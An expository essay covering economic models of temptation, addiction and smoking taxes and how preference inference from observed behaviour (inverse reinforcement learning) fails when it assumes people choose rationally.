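Another possibility is that the dieter prefers the healthy option even as she reaches for the donut, but finds it hard to resist. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this idea in 2001. In their theory, how well off someone is depends on what was on the menu as well as on what she chose. For a menu $A$,

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,\big[u(x) + v(x)\big] - \max_{y \in A} v(y).$$

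Here $u$ measures how good an option is apart from any temptation, and $v$ measures how tempting it is. If she chooses $x$ when the most tempting option is $y$, her self-control cost is $v(y) - v(x)$. This cost is zero if she gives in, or if nothing on the menu was more tempting than $x$.

Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, extends this to sequences of decisions. Following a distinction that psychologists often make, he describes a decision as the product of a fast, impulsive system and a slower, reflective one, and he adds that nobody should picture two little people fighting inside the head. In his example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The impulsive system has a reward of 1 for the donut and 0 for the kale. The reflective system has −1 for the donut and 1 for the kale. She chooses the snack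 with the highest value of

$$r_2(a) - \psi\,\big[r_1(a^*) - r_1(a)\big],$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the impulsive and reflective systems, $a^*$ is the snack that the impulsive system favours (the donut), and $\psi$ is how much it costs her to override the impulse.

If she is going to eat the snack now, the donut is worth −1, since there is no impulse to override. The kale is worth $1 - \psi(1-0)$, or $1-\psi$. She chooses the kale if

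$$1 - \psi \ge -1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \psi \le 2.$$

Now suppose she orders today and eats tomorrow. The two systems discount tomorrow's rewards by the factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and the impulsive system is less patient, so $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2$. The donut is worth $-\gamma_2$ and the kale $\gamma_2 - \psi\gamma_1$. She orders the kale if

$$\gamma_2 - \psi\gamma_1 \ge -\gamma_2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \psi \le \frac{2\gamma_2}{\gamma_1}.$$

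The second limit is higher because a day's delay weakens the temptation more than it weakens her reasons for resisting. With $\gamma_1 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.99$, the values Peysakhovich uses in a simulation, the second limit is 3.3. So if her $\psi$ is between 2 and 3.3, she eats a donut today and orders kale for tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting produces the same pattern, but neither system discounts hyperbolically.

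The two explanations differ about what happens at the moment of choice. Say $\psi$ is 3. As she eats the donut, this dieter still thinks, on reflection, that the kale is better by 2 points, but resisting the donut would take away 3. (Watson's woman who decides that resisting a drink isn't worth the effort is in a similar position.) If she forced herself to drink the kale, she would get −2, which is worse than the −1 from the donut. If somebody took the donut away, she would drink the kale without a struggle and get 1. Telling her to try harder would therefore be bad advice, but not putting a donut in front of her would help a lot.

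Adding a healthy option helps a dieter less if the tempting one remains. Peysakhovich considers a canteen that will have only donuts tomorrow unless the dieter pays today for it to stock kale as well. If $\psi$ is above 2, she won't pay, because she knows she would eat the donut anyway. A dieter with a $\psi$ of 1.5 would choose the kale but would still gain 1.5 points if the donuts disappeared. Her record would show that she repeatedly chose kale smoothies, but not how much effort this took.

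In Peysakhovich's simulation, a walker moves around a grid containing a donut and a kale smoothie, with $\psi$ set to 5. It goes around the donut to reach the kale when it starts in the corner, but eats the donut when it starts close by. The width of the detour depends on what the impulsive system expects. If that system always expects to get the donut later, turning away carries a penalty at every step, so the walker takes a wide detour. If the system anticipates the detour, the walker passes one step from the donut. Peysakhovich regards it as an open empirical question which assumption is closer to how people behave.

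He also argues that a model with two lasting systems makes it easier to say what would benefit someone. With hyperbolic discounting, a person's ranking of options changes over time, so somebody has to decide which ranking counts. With two systems, we can ask what the reflective one favours, if we assume its rewards are the person's true ones. That assumption might be reasonable for the dieter, but it would be a bad one for the woman with anorexia, whose reflective system could favour skipping the meal.

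### Rational addiction

In addiction, using a drug changes how much someone wants it later. Both accounts so far leave this out, so in them the hundredth donut is as tempting as the first. Becker and Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction includes this effect in a model in which the addict makes no mistakes.

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, explain how it works. Past smoking builds up a stock, which part of the smoker's body and habits carries forward and which fades gradually if he stops. In Gruber and Köszegi's version, the stock next period is

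$$S_{t+1} = (1-d)(S_t + a_t),$$

where $a_t$ is how much he smokes now and $d$ is here the share of the stock that fades each period. A larger stock has two effects. It makes him worse off overall, and it makes each additional cigarette more valuable to him. The smoker knows all this. When he lights a cigarette, he takes into account both its price in money and what it will do to his later health and cravings, and he smokes only if it is still worth it.

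An invented example shows how someone could knowingly choose addiction. Suppose that each day of smoking leaves an addicted man 1 point worse off than a non-smoker, and that quitting means one day at −5, after which he is as well off as a non-smoker. If he discounts exponentially with $\gamma = 0.75$ per day, smoking for the rest of his life is worth $-1/(1-0.75) = -4$. By his own standards he is right to keep smoking, even though he would be better off if he had never become addicted. He could have foreseen this on his first day, when the addiction ahead was worth −3 to him, so he would have started only if that day's pleasure was worth more than 3. A more patient man, with $\gamma = 0.9$, would value a lifetime of smoking at −10 and quit today.

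The theory makes a prediction that economists can test. If a smoker expects to smoke less next year, perhaps because the price will rise, a cigarette today is less valuable to him. Part of its value came from making later cigarettes more enjoyable, and he now expects fewer of them. So an expected price rise should reduce smoking before it happens. (This needs smoking that can fall gradually. The man in the example can only smoke or quit, and he would wait for the price to go up before quitting.)

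### Do smokers respond to future prices?

In 1994 Becker, Michael Grossman and Murphy tested the prediction with cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. They found that sales in a given year were lower where prices were higher the following year, and other researchers found similar effects.

Gruber and Köszegi doubted that these studies had shown much. Smokers would have needed to know next year's prices, but legislatures had enacted only 8 of 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance. States where smoking was already falling may also have kept raising taxes, which would make future prices appear to affect present sales. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed for different trends in different states, the sign of the effect reversed.

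They designed a better test using the gap between when a state enacts a cigarette tax and when the tax takes effect. During those weeks or months, smokers can know that the price will rise before it does. Sales figures were misleading because people stocked up. In November 1988, California announced that its tax would rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack in January. Sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December, then fell to about 6.

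To measure smoking itself, Gruber and Köszegi used American birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which covered about 4 million births a year and in most states recorded how much the mother smoked. Mothers smoked less after a state had announced a tax increase but before it came into force. The effect implies that announcing a 10% price rise reduced their smoking by a little under 2% before the price went up.

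This is good evidence against the idea that smokers think only about the present. But it comes from women about to give birth, who have special reasons to think about the future. The announcements might also have made some women less willing to admit to smoking. Gruber and Köszegi looked for signs of this and found none, but they couldn't rule it out.

### Present-biased addicts

It would be natural to conclude that Becker and Murphy were right about smokers. Gruber and Köszegi showed that this doesn't follow. They kept the whole of the rational addiction model except for its exponential discounting. In its place they used a simplified relative of hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson had made popular. The smoker multiplies everything in the future by an extra factor $\beta$, so the weights on today, tomorrow and the day after are

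$$1,\quad \beta\gamma,\quad \beta\gamma^2.$$

When $\beta$ is 1, this is ordinary exponential discounting. When $\beta$ is less than 1, the smoker is *present-biased*, meaning that he gives today extra weight over every later day but weighs tomorrow and the day after more equally.

Suppose the man in the earlier example, who loses 1 point for every day of smoking and 5 for quitting, has $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.7$. If he quits today, he loses 5. If he smokes today and quits tomorrow, he loses $1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 5 = 4.15$ by today's reckoning. If he smokes forever, he loses 7.3. So he prefers to quit tomorrow. If he is naive, he'll make the same calculation tomorrow and put it off again, and he could go on like this for years while sincerely intending to quit. A sophisticated smoker can't count on himself to quit tomorrow. He would rather wait three days than quit now, but not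 four, so he has a reason to quit soon.

The naive smoker has a cigarette every day despite planning to stop. The less patient man, with $\gamma = 0.75$ and no present bias, also has one every day, but he didn't plan to stop.

Present-biased smokers also respond to future prices. If the habit is strong enough, they smoke less today when they expect to smoke less later, because smoking less now makes it easier to cut down then. Gruber and Köszegi found that their model's predictions were so close to those of rational addiction that they couldn't tell the two apart with their data. In principle, they could have measured present bias by comparing how smokers respond to price rises nearer and further in the future, but their estimates were too imprecise.

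They favoured present bias because of other evidence, including what young smokers expect. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they wouldn't be smoking in five years, but only 31% had quit by then. Seniors who smoked more than a pack a day were no better at predicting. Five years later, 72% of those in this group who had expected to be smoking still smoked, as did 74% of those who had expected not to be.

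A defender of rational addiction could answer that people learn how hard quitting is only by trying. Gruber and Köszegi accept that failed attempts don't strictly contradict a model in which smokers are consistent but uncertain. However, they think it implausible that smokers learn so slowly when a typical smoker tries to quit every eight and a half months. Smokers may also differ in how short-sighted they are. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, an earlier test of Becker and Murphy's theory, found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older and better educated smokers.

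The right cigarette tax depends heavily on which model is correct. If smokers are rational addicts, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm that smoking does to other people. One widely cited estimate put that harm at 33 cents a pack, leaving out second-hand smoke and low birth weight. If smokers are present-biased, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to themselves against their own long-run wishes.

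Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm to smokers by valuing the years of life they lose. They assumed that smokers die 6.1 years early on average and used standard economic values for a year of life, which gave a cost of about $30 a pack. With a fairly mild present bias ($\beta = 0.9$ per month), they concluded that the cigarette tax should be at least a dollar a pack higher than the rational addiction model implies. For naive smokers it should be higher still, possibly much higher, because it would also have to offset their false belief that they are about to quit.

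The extra dollar depends on a judgement about whose preferences count. Gruber and Köszegi used the smoker's long-run preferences, which give today no special weight, because a smoker would use these preferences if he were voting today on a tax that began tomorrow. That is a sensible reason, but the smoking data could not have shown it. Gruber and Mullainathan write in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* that the existing evidence on smoking fits both models equally well, yet under rational addiction a cigarette tax makes smokers worse off.

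### When cues take over

In all the models above, a smoker compares the options and picks the one they prefer at that moment. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel argue that this doesn't match what addicts often report, which is that they knew they were making a mistake as they made it. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from three premises: addicts often use drugs by mistake, experience makes them sensitive to cues that trigger these mistakes, and they understand this susceptibility and try to manage it.

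In the model, a person is always in one of two modes. In the "cold" mode he considers all his options and their consequences, much like Becker and Murphy's addicts. In the "hot" mode he uses the drug regardless of his preferences. Cues such as the smell of smoke or the sight of a familiar bar can switch him from cold to hot, and the switch is more likely the more he has used in the past. In the cold mode he knows about this risk, so a former drinker might turn down an invitation to a pub because he doesn't trust himself once he is inside.

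The model allows some drug use to be rational. A smoker in the cold mode may decide that, all things considered, he wants a cigarette. An hour later, the smell of coffee may trigger him to smoke another that he didn't want. A record of how much he smokes doesn't distinguish between the two.

Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, explain where the hot mode might come from. The brain has a fast, simple mechanism that learns which actions soon lead to rewards, and slower reasoning can overrule it. With ordinary goods, the mechanism learns from how rewarding they turn out to be. Addictive drugs also act on the mechanism directly, so it can push someone towards a drug out of proportion to any pleasure the drug gives. This is close to Robinson and Berridge's account of wanting without liking.

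*Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2002), an earlier version, puts more emphasis on attention. A cue fixes the person's attention on the drug, so he fails to consider the alternatives or the consequences. That would explain why recovering alcoholics who have been sober for years still go to AA meetings. They get no new information there, but the meetings keep reminding them of the consequences of drinking.

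Two other facts persuaded Bernheim and Rangel that cues matter. Smokers who decide to quit usually fail. In 2000, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely and 41% stopped for at least a day trying to, but only 4.7% managed more than three months. Surroundings also seem to make a large difference. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the time. A plausible explanation is that home had fewer reminders of the drug, although the veterans may have differed from other addicts in other ways.

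The claim that preferences have no influence in the hot mode is hard to accept literally. Caplan's gun test counts against it, since most people could probably resist a craving at gunpoint. Bernheim and Rangel agree that drug users respond to prices, and in their model this happens in the cold mode, when people can decide whether to risk meeting a cue. But an addict who passes up a drug at the last moment for cash would be evidence against a mode in which use always happens. It may be better to read the hot mode as a simplification of a state in which ordinary incentives have much less effect. The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein had earlier proposed something closer to this, in which a person in a hot state follows a false set of preferences instead of none.

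Many people give up drugs without treatment, and *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that Bernheim and Rangel's model doesn't explicitly cover this. The paper proposes adding a process in which drug use becomes less rewarding with age and control over cues improves. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* develops a related model with two selves, in which a cue can bring on present bias. Testing this two-self model fully requires evidence other than people's choices.

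Bernheim and Rangel's advice on taxes conflicts with Gruber and Köszegi's. A tax does not stop someone in the hot mode. He buys the cigarettes anyway and has less money afterwards, so the burden falls on people already suffering from addiction. Bernheim and Rangel find that in some circumstances a government should even subsidise a drug that people use too much. In the same circumstances a ban might work better than a tax, since it can make the drug harder to get when price no longer matters to the user. They prefer measures that help people control themselves, such as limits on advertising, reminders of a drug's harm, and support for treatment.

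The table applies each model to someone who smokes every day.

| Model | What the daily smoker wants | Why they smoke | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | To smoke, given the habit they have | Quitting would cost them more than it is worth to them | An easier way to quit; a higher price would only hurt them |
| Present bias, naive | To quit, but not today | They expect to quit tomorrow, and tomorrow they expect the same again | A higher price, or finding out that they will keep putting it off |
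| Present bias, sophisticated | To smoke less in the long run than they do | Today's cigarette outweighs the future harm, and they know later days will be the same | A higher price, or a commitment device that works |
| Self-control cost | On reflection, not to smoke | Resisting takes more effort than it is worth | Keeping cigarettes out of reach, or anything that weakens the temptation |
| Cue-triggered use | In the cold mode, often not to smoke | A cue puts them in a state where they smoke regardless | Fewer cues, reminders of the harm, and treatment; a higher price may only cost them money |

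## How the method concludes that people want what they repeatedly choose

In several of the models above, someone smokes every day but, on reflection, doesn't want to be a smoker. An observer who assumes that choices are noisily rational has to attribute the smoking to reward, because that assumption allows no other explanation.

1. People choose whatever has the most reward for them, apart from random errors.
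2. Random errors don't favour any particular option, so they average out over many choices.
3. So the option that someone chooses most often is the one they value most.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and for many people the premises are close enough to the truth. The contented glutton eats donuts because he likes them. If he sometimes picks a salad by mistake, a few weeks of lunches will still show what he prefers. Becker and Murphy's rational addict also does what he prefers, given his habit.

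A lapse breaks the assumption that errors are random. The dieter errs towards the donut whenever the tray is in front of her. Unwanted salads on other days don't balance these errors, so watching her for longer doesn't cancel them out. Similarly, if bathroom scales are sometimes a kilo too high and sometimes a kilo too low, the average of a hundred weighings will be about right, but if they are always two kilos too high, the average will be precise and still two kilos too high.

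### Working backwards from the dieter's lunches

We can calculate the size of the error for the dieter who chose between a donut and a vegetarian meal, since we made up her rewards. With hyperbolic discounting and $k=1$, the donut is worth 6 to her at the counter and the meal 5. Suppose she chooses noisily, with a noise parameter of 1. Then

$$P(\text{donut}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-5)}} \approx 0.73.$$

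An observer sees the dieter take the donut on 73% of days, close to the 30 days in 40 in the first example. The observer gets the noise parameter right but assumes that she doesn't discount. From the log odds, $\ln(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, the observer infers that the donut's reward is 1 point higher than the meal's. Without discounting, the donut's total reward is 2 and the meal's is 8, so the true difference is −6. The estimate has the wrong sign and is off by 7 points. If the dieter had chosen by her undiscounted rewards, with the same amount of noise, she would have taken the donut about once in 400 lunches.

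The +1 gap is correct by her own reckoning only at the counter, where she doesn't give the sluggish afternoon as much weight as the pleasure of eating. Someone who takes choices at face value could use that reckoning to object to calling −6 the true gap, since −6 weighs the two equally. But one step earlier, she puts the meal ahead by two-thirds of a point, and if she had to order then, she would choose the donut only 34% of the time.

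Suppose the canteen lets staff order from their desks on alternate days, and the observer pools all the orders. She leans clearly towards the donut in one situation and towards the meal in the other, but in the pooled data the donut's share is about 53.5% and the estimated gap is +0.14. The observer would conclude that she hardly minds which lunch she gets, and an assistant relying on that estimate would have little reason to help her order early.

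Even the sign of the estimate depends on which orders the observer records. With these numbers, the method infers that the woman prefers the donut if more than about 41% of the recorded choices were made at the counter, and that she prefers the meal otherwise. Data from the canteen's till and its ordering app could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about her.

### The donut and the kale smoothie

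The dieter's lapses come from hyperbolic discounting, but the inference also fails when lapses happen because self-control takes effort. Peysakhovich tested this with the simulated walker described earlier, which eats the donut if it starts nearby but goes around it to reach the kale smoothie if it starts in the corner. Its impulsive system likes donuts and its reflective system doesn't. The walker moves one square at a time in one of four directions, and the walk ends when it reaches either snack.

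Peysakhovich generated 50 walks with very little noise from every square without a snack, for each of two versions of the walker. In the naive version, the impulsive system always expects to get the donut later, and in the sophisticated version it anticipates the detour. He then used the true discount factors to find the rewards that made the walks most probable under three behavioural models: a rational walker and the two dual-system walkers. A wrong answer therefore could not be due to a shortage of data or a bad guess about patience.

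| Model fitted to the walks | Result for the naive walker | Result for the sophisticated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The walker likes donuts | The walker likes donuts |
| Naive dual-system | Only the impulsive system likes donuts | Wrong, like the rational model |
| Sophisticated dual-system | Correct order of preferences | Only the impulsive system likes donuts |

The rational model fails because of the walks that start near the donut. The walker eats it, and a rational walker that disliked donuts would have gone somewhere else, so the model can fit these walks only by giving the donut a positive reward. The walker's patience pushes that inferred reward higher. With the reflective system's discount factor of 0.99, walking five extra steps to the kale would reduce the kale's value by only about 5%, so a rational walker would stop at the donut only if it valued the donut almost as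 much as the kale.

A dual-system model gave the right answer whenever its assumption about the impulsive system was correct, but in only one of two cases when the assumption was wrong. So even a method that accounts for people's trouble with self-control can wrongly conclude that they like donuts if it is mistaken about how that trouble works.

Peysakhovich then considers a designer who must decide whether this agent would rather have a donut or nothing. A designer who trusted the rational model would give the agent the donut. But by the reflective system's rewards, the donut is worth −1 and nothing is worth 0, so the agent would be better off without the designer's help. The simulation assumes that the reflective rewards are the ones that count. It shows what would go wrong if people were like the walker, but it can't tell us how many people are like that.

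### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans examined how the error develops as an observer collects more data. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day she has delayed. If she misses the deadline, she gets no reward. The observer knows how much working lowers her utility and wants to infer $R$. Alice waits for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

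A perfectly rational Alice would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because waiting gains her nothing and slightly reduces the reward. An observer who assumes noisily rational choice therefore treats each day of waiting as evidence that she doesn't think the paper is worth the work. After six days, this observer is very confident that $R$ is less than 1. When Alice then writes the paper, the observer's average estimate of $R$ only returns to roughly where it was before the first day, although writing it ought to be good evidence that she cares about it. The observer didn't know in advance how noisy Alice's choices were, and now attributes all nine days to a lot of noise, so her behaviour reveals little about $R$ either way.

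Steinhardt and Evans repeated the calculation for an observer who thinks Alice might be either noisily rational or a hyperbolic discounter. This observer never becomes confident that she doesn't care, because a hyperbolic discounter can put off a paper she cares about. Suppose that $R$ is 2.5, or two and a half times the effort of writing the paper, that it arrives a day after she works, and that Alice is naive with a $k$ of 1 per day. Ignoring the tiny penalty, writing the paper today is worth $-1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25$ to her, and writing it tomorrow is worth $-1/2 + 2.5/3 \approx 0.33$. So she decides to write it tomorrow, and she makes the same decision each day until the last, when she writes it because the only alternative is to get nothing.

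An assistant that relied on the estimate from day six might have dropped the paper from Alice's to-do list. Her deadline eventually gives the observer a reason to reconsider, but quitting smoking usually has no deadline. A naive smoker who always means to quit tomorrow keeps smoking, and the observer becomes more and more certain that he doesn't want to quit.

### When willpower succeeds

The method can also misread people who resist temptation. Suppose two colleagues, each with a noise parameter of 1, choose between a donut and a kale smoothie. Donuts don't tempt the first, who prefers kale by half a point. The second is like Peysakhovich's dieter, with a $\psi$ of 1.5. On reflection she prefers kale by 2 points, but the effort of resisting the donut reduces that advantage by 1.5, which also leaves half a point. Both choose the kale about 62% of the time.

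An observer who assumes noisily rational choice infers a gap of 0.5 for each. That estimate is correct for the first colleague, but it understates how much the second cares about eating well and leaves out the effort.

The mistake could do more harm to someone who abstains completely. A man who hasn't had a drink for ten years but struggles at every office party has the same drinking record over those years as a man who never liked alcohol. An assistant that concluded he didn't like alcohol might fill his fridge with beer before his guests arrive.

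Sometimes the effort to resist temptation shows up in behaviour, but an observer who assumes that people are rational, and so have no temptations to guard against, will explain it wrongly. Beth takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop, and a recovering alcoholic spends three evenings a week at AA meetings. The observer has to suppose that Beth likes the longer route and that the alcoholic enjoys the meetings, or else dismiss both choices as noise.

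### Why accurate predictions don't reveal the mistake

The usual way to check a statistical model is to see whether it predicts new data. The observer who thinks the dieter prefers donuts by 1 point will predict that she takes one on 73% of days next month, and will be right. The prediction depends only on the difference in how attractive the two lunches are to her at the counter. The observer has estimated that difference correctly but mistakes it for the difference in their rewards.

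An observer who pooled orders from the counter and the desk would do worse, expecting donuts 53.5% of the time in both places when the actual rates are 73% at the counter and 34% at the desk. The observer could easily fix this by letting the reward depend on where she orders. If the donut's reward is ahead by 1 at the counter and behind by 0.67 at the desk, every prediction is correct, though neither value is close to −6.

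A repair of this kind is nearly always available. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that if a person has at least some chance of taking each action in each state, there is always a reward function under which noisily rational choice would produce exactly the same behaviour. An observer who is willing to consider any reward function can therefore never find behaviour that counts against the assumption. (Even an observer with the right behavioural model may be unable to settle on one reward function, which is a separate problem.)

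Predictive accuracy is an even weaker test of an explanation when people act on long-term goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who thinks this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small mistakes about the details would bring their accuracy below 99%, and the worse explanation would then score higher.

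Smokers' attempts to quit are similarly rare. The typical smoker in Gruber and Köszegi's account tries to quit every eight and a half months, or about once in 260 days. If each attempt lasted a single day, someone who predicted smoking every day would be right 99.6% of the time, despite being wrong on the days that best reveal the wish to quit.

One could reply that the details of someone's behaviour would reveal their goal, so an observer who understood the goal would eventually make better predictions. For example, a person studying for an exam doesn't study the same way as a person reading textbooks for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent. Linguists had good grounds for thinking that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet for a long time models that ignored this structure predicted the next word better than models that used it.

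### How wrong can the behavioural model be?

The observers in these examples left out something important about how people choose. No behavioural model will be perfect, so in practice we need to know how much error an observer can tolerate.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper shows that an observer with unlimited data who only needs to know which actions are best can assume noisily rational choice even when that assumption is quite wrong. In every state, the person must take the best action more often than any other and have some chance of taking each of the rest. If so, the pattern of mistakes doesn't matter. Otherwise, the observer may not identify the best actions.

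The dieter at the counter doesn't meet the condition. The meal is better by her undiscounted rewards, but she takes it only 27% of the time. If she had taken the donut on 40% of days, the observer would have correctly inferred that she preferred the meal. So when there are two options, lapses reverse the inferred preference only if they happen more than half the time. Less frequent lapses still distort the estimated strength of the preference. At 40%, the estimated gap would be about −0.4, when the true gap is −6.

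An assistant often needs to know more than which action is best, because the best one may not be available. If it has to rank every possible policy and assumes that people choose in a noisily rational way, it can rely on its ranking only if that assumption is correct in everything except the noise parameter. If it instead assumes that people always choose perfectly, that assumption must be entirely correct.

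These guarantees also require the observer to know the person's discount rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a rate close to the true one doesn't guarantee a reward function close to the true one, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the observer assumes exponential discounting and gets the rate even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

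The proof uses changes to the reward function that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Give each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, and whenever the person moves from $s$ to $s'$, add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The person gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering the new state and loses $\Phi(s')$ on leaving it one step later. If their discount factor is $\gamma$, that later loss is worth exactly $\gamma\Phi(s')$ at the time they enter, so the two cancel and their behaviour stays the same. If it is a slightly different number $\gamma'$, there is a remainder of $(\gamma-\gamma')\Phi(s')$, which can be as large as you like if $\Phi(s')$ is large enough.

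For example, suppose an evening's drinking is worth +100 at the time and −110 the next morning. A drinker with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at $100 - 99 = 1$, so he behaves exactly like someone who gets a small pleasure from drinking and no hangover. An observer who thinks his discount factor is 0.92 will also infer a total value of 1, but at 0.92 his true rewards add up to $100 - 101.2 = -1.2$. An assistant planning with a discount factor of 0.92 would therefore pour him a drink if it used the observer's reward function, but not if it used the true one.

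This result describes the worst case. In most reward functions, large gains and losses don't nearly cancel, so a small error in the discount rate may do little harm. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer might avoid the problem by ruling out some reward functions in advance, as long as the true one isn't among them. That would be risky with temptation, where one would expect a large pleasure now and a large harm later. Estimates of people's discount rates also vary widely. The 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, but the dieter example shows that ignoring hyperbolic discounting altogether can reverse the inferred preference.

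Another theorem in the same paper shows that, under noisily rational choice, two people can behave almost identically while their reward functions are nearly opposite. Someone who prefers donuts to salads by 0.01 will choose a donut 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers salads by 0.01 will choose a donut 49.75% of the time. Skalse and Abate's measure treats these two people as opposites because it ignores the overall size of the rewards. But if the observer is roughly right about the noise, mixing them up would leave either of them almost no worse off.

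### Whether better models give better answers

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They start with a worst case for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. Whatever the data, there could be a person whose behaviour differs only slightly from the assumed model and whose rewards the observer would still get badly wrong. But this person would have to be very odd, with the differences concentrated on exactly the actions the observer happened to record.

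They then prove that under certain conditions the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the set of numbers that define the person's true reward function, and $\tilde\theta$ is the observer's estimate of them. The person's actual policy is $\pi^*$, and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy the observer's model would predict from the true rewards. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant $c$ comes from the main condition, which concerns how the probability of an action changes as rewards change. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding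 must never lead them to prefer vanilla. Hong and colleagues show that this condition fails in a simple navigation problem. They also assume that the data determine a single reward function.

Their experiments agreed with the theorem. In one, simulated short-sighted walkers were too ready to settle for a nearby reward instead of going on to a larger one. In another, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game where the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually changed the observer's model from a near-perfect player to a realistic one, the estimates of the pad's position improved steadily, and small errors in the model never caused huge errors in the estimate.

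This is good evidence that improving a nearly correct model is worthwhile. It is less reassuring when the observer's model leaves out temptation, because the right-hand side of the formula measures how well the model predicts behaviour from the *true* rewards. From the dieter's true rewards, the observer's model predicts a donut once in 400 lunches, but she has one on 73% of days. With so large a gap, the theorem permits a very large error. The Lunar Lander players also wanted to land on the pad and were bad at it, whereas the dieter acts against her own plans.

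Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' measure of error because two reward functions can be very close by that measure and still rank all policies in opposite orders. The two diners with nearly tied preferences are an example, though it seems better to describe their preferences as close than as opposite. A stronger objection is that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often their main condition holds in practice, although many natural biases satisfied it in their experiments.

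*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared leaving a bias out with getting its size wrong. It used simulated people because a real person's reward function isn't available to check the answer against. They had biases such as short-sightedness, over-optimism and hyperbolic discounting, and acted in small, randomly generated decision problems with 64 possible reward functions. Treating them as noisily rational could lead to such poor inferences that the observer would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep the initial guess. In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another was also better than assuming there was none.

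In one of their examples, a short-sighted walker heads for the only reward within its planning range and misses another further away. An observer who assumes noisily rational choice infers that the reward the walker chose can't be much smaller than the other. Chan and colleagues' results suggest that even a crude allowance for short-sightedness would help here. But in Peysakhovich's walker example, a dual-system model with one wrong detail did no better than the rational model, which is a reason not to rely too much on crude allowances.

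Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, tried to avoid choosing a behavioural model. They train a system on many examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data this gives the best possible estimates, provided that the people it is later used on behave like those in the training examples. It worked well on simulated robot tasks, where the researchers knew the rewards because they had set them. To train such a system on dieters, someone would first have to find out what many of them really want.

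## Why more observation of the same behaviour does not settle the question

An observer who assumes the wrong behavioural model gets people's rewards wrong, and can't fix this by learning the model from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour is enough to separate the rewards from the model. However long the observer watches a smoker, his behaviour alone won't show both what he wants and how he fails to get it.

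### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. A planner is a behavioural model that can take any form at all, and it contains all of the person's good sense, biases and weaknesses. If $p$ is the planner, $R$ the reward function and $\pi$ the person's policy, the pair explains the person when

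$$p(R) = \pi.$$

In the best case, the observer already knows the person's policy. It can predict what the person would do in any situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

The table shows four ways to split the policy of a man who smokes whenever he can but would put his cigarette out at gunpoint.

| How he chooses | His reward function | What he wants, on this account |
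|---|---|---|
| He takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | To smoke, except at gunpoint |
| He follows a fixed list of actions and ignores rewards | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| He takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he actually does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Not to smoke, except at gunpoint |
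| He does what is best for him unless a craving gets in the way | High for good health, low for illness | To quit |

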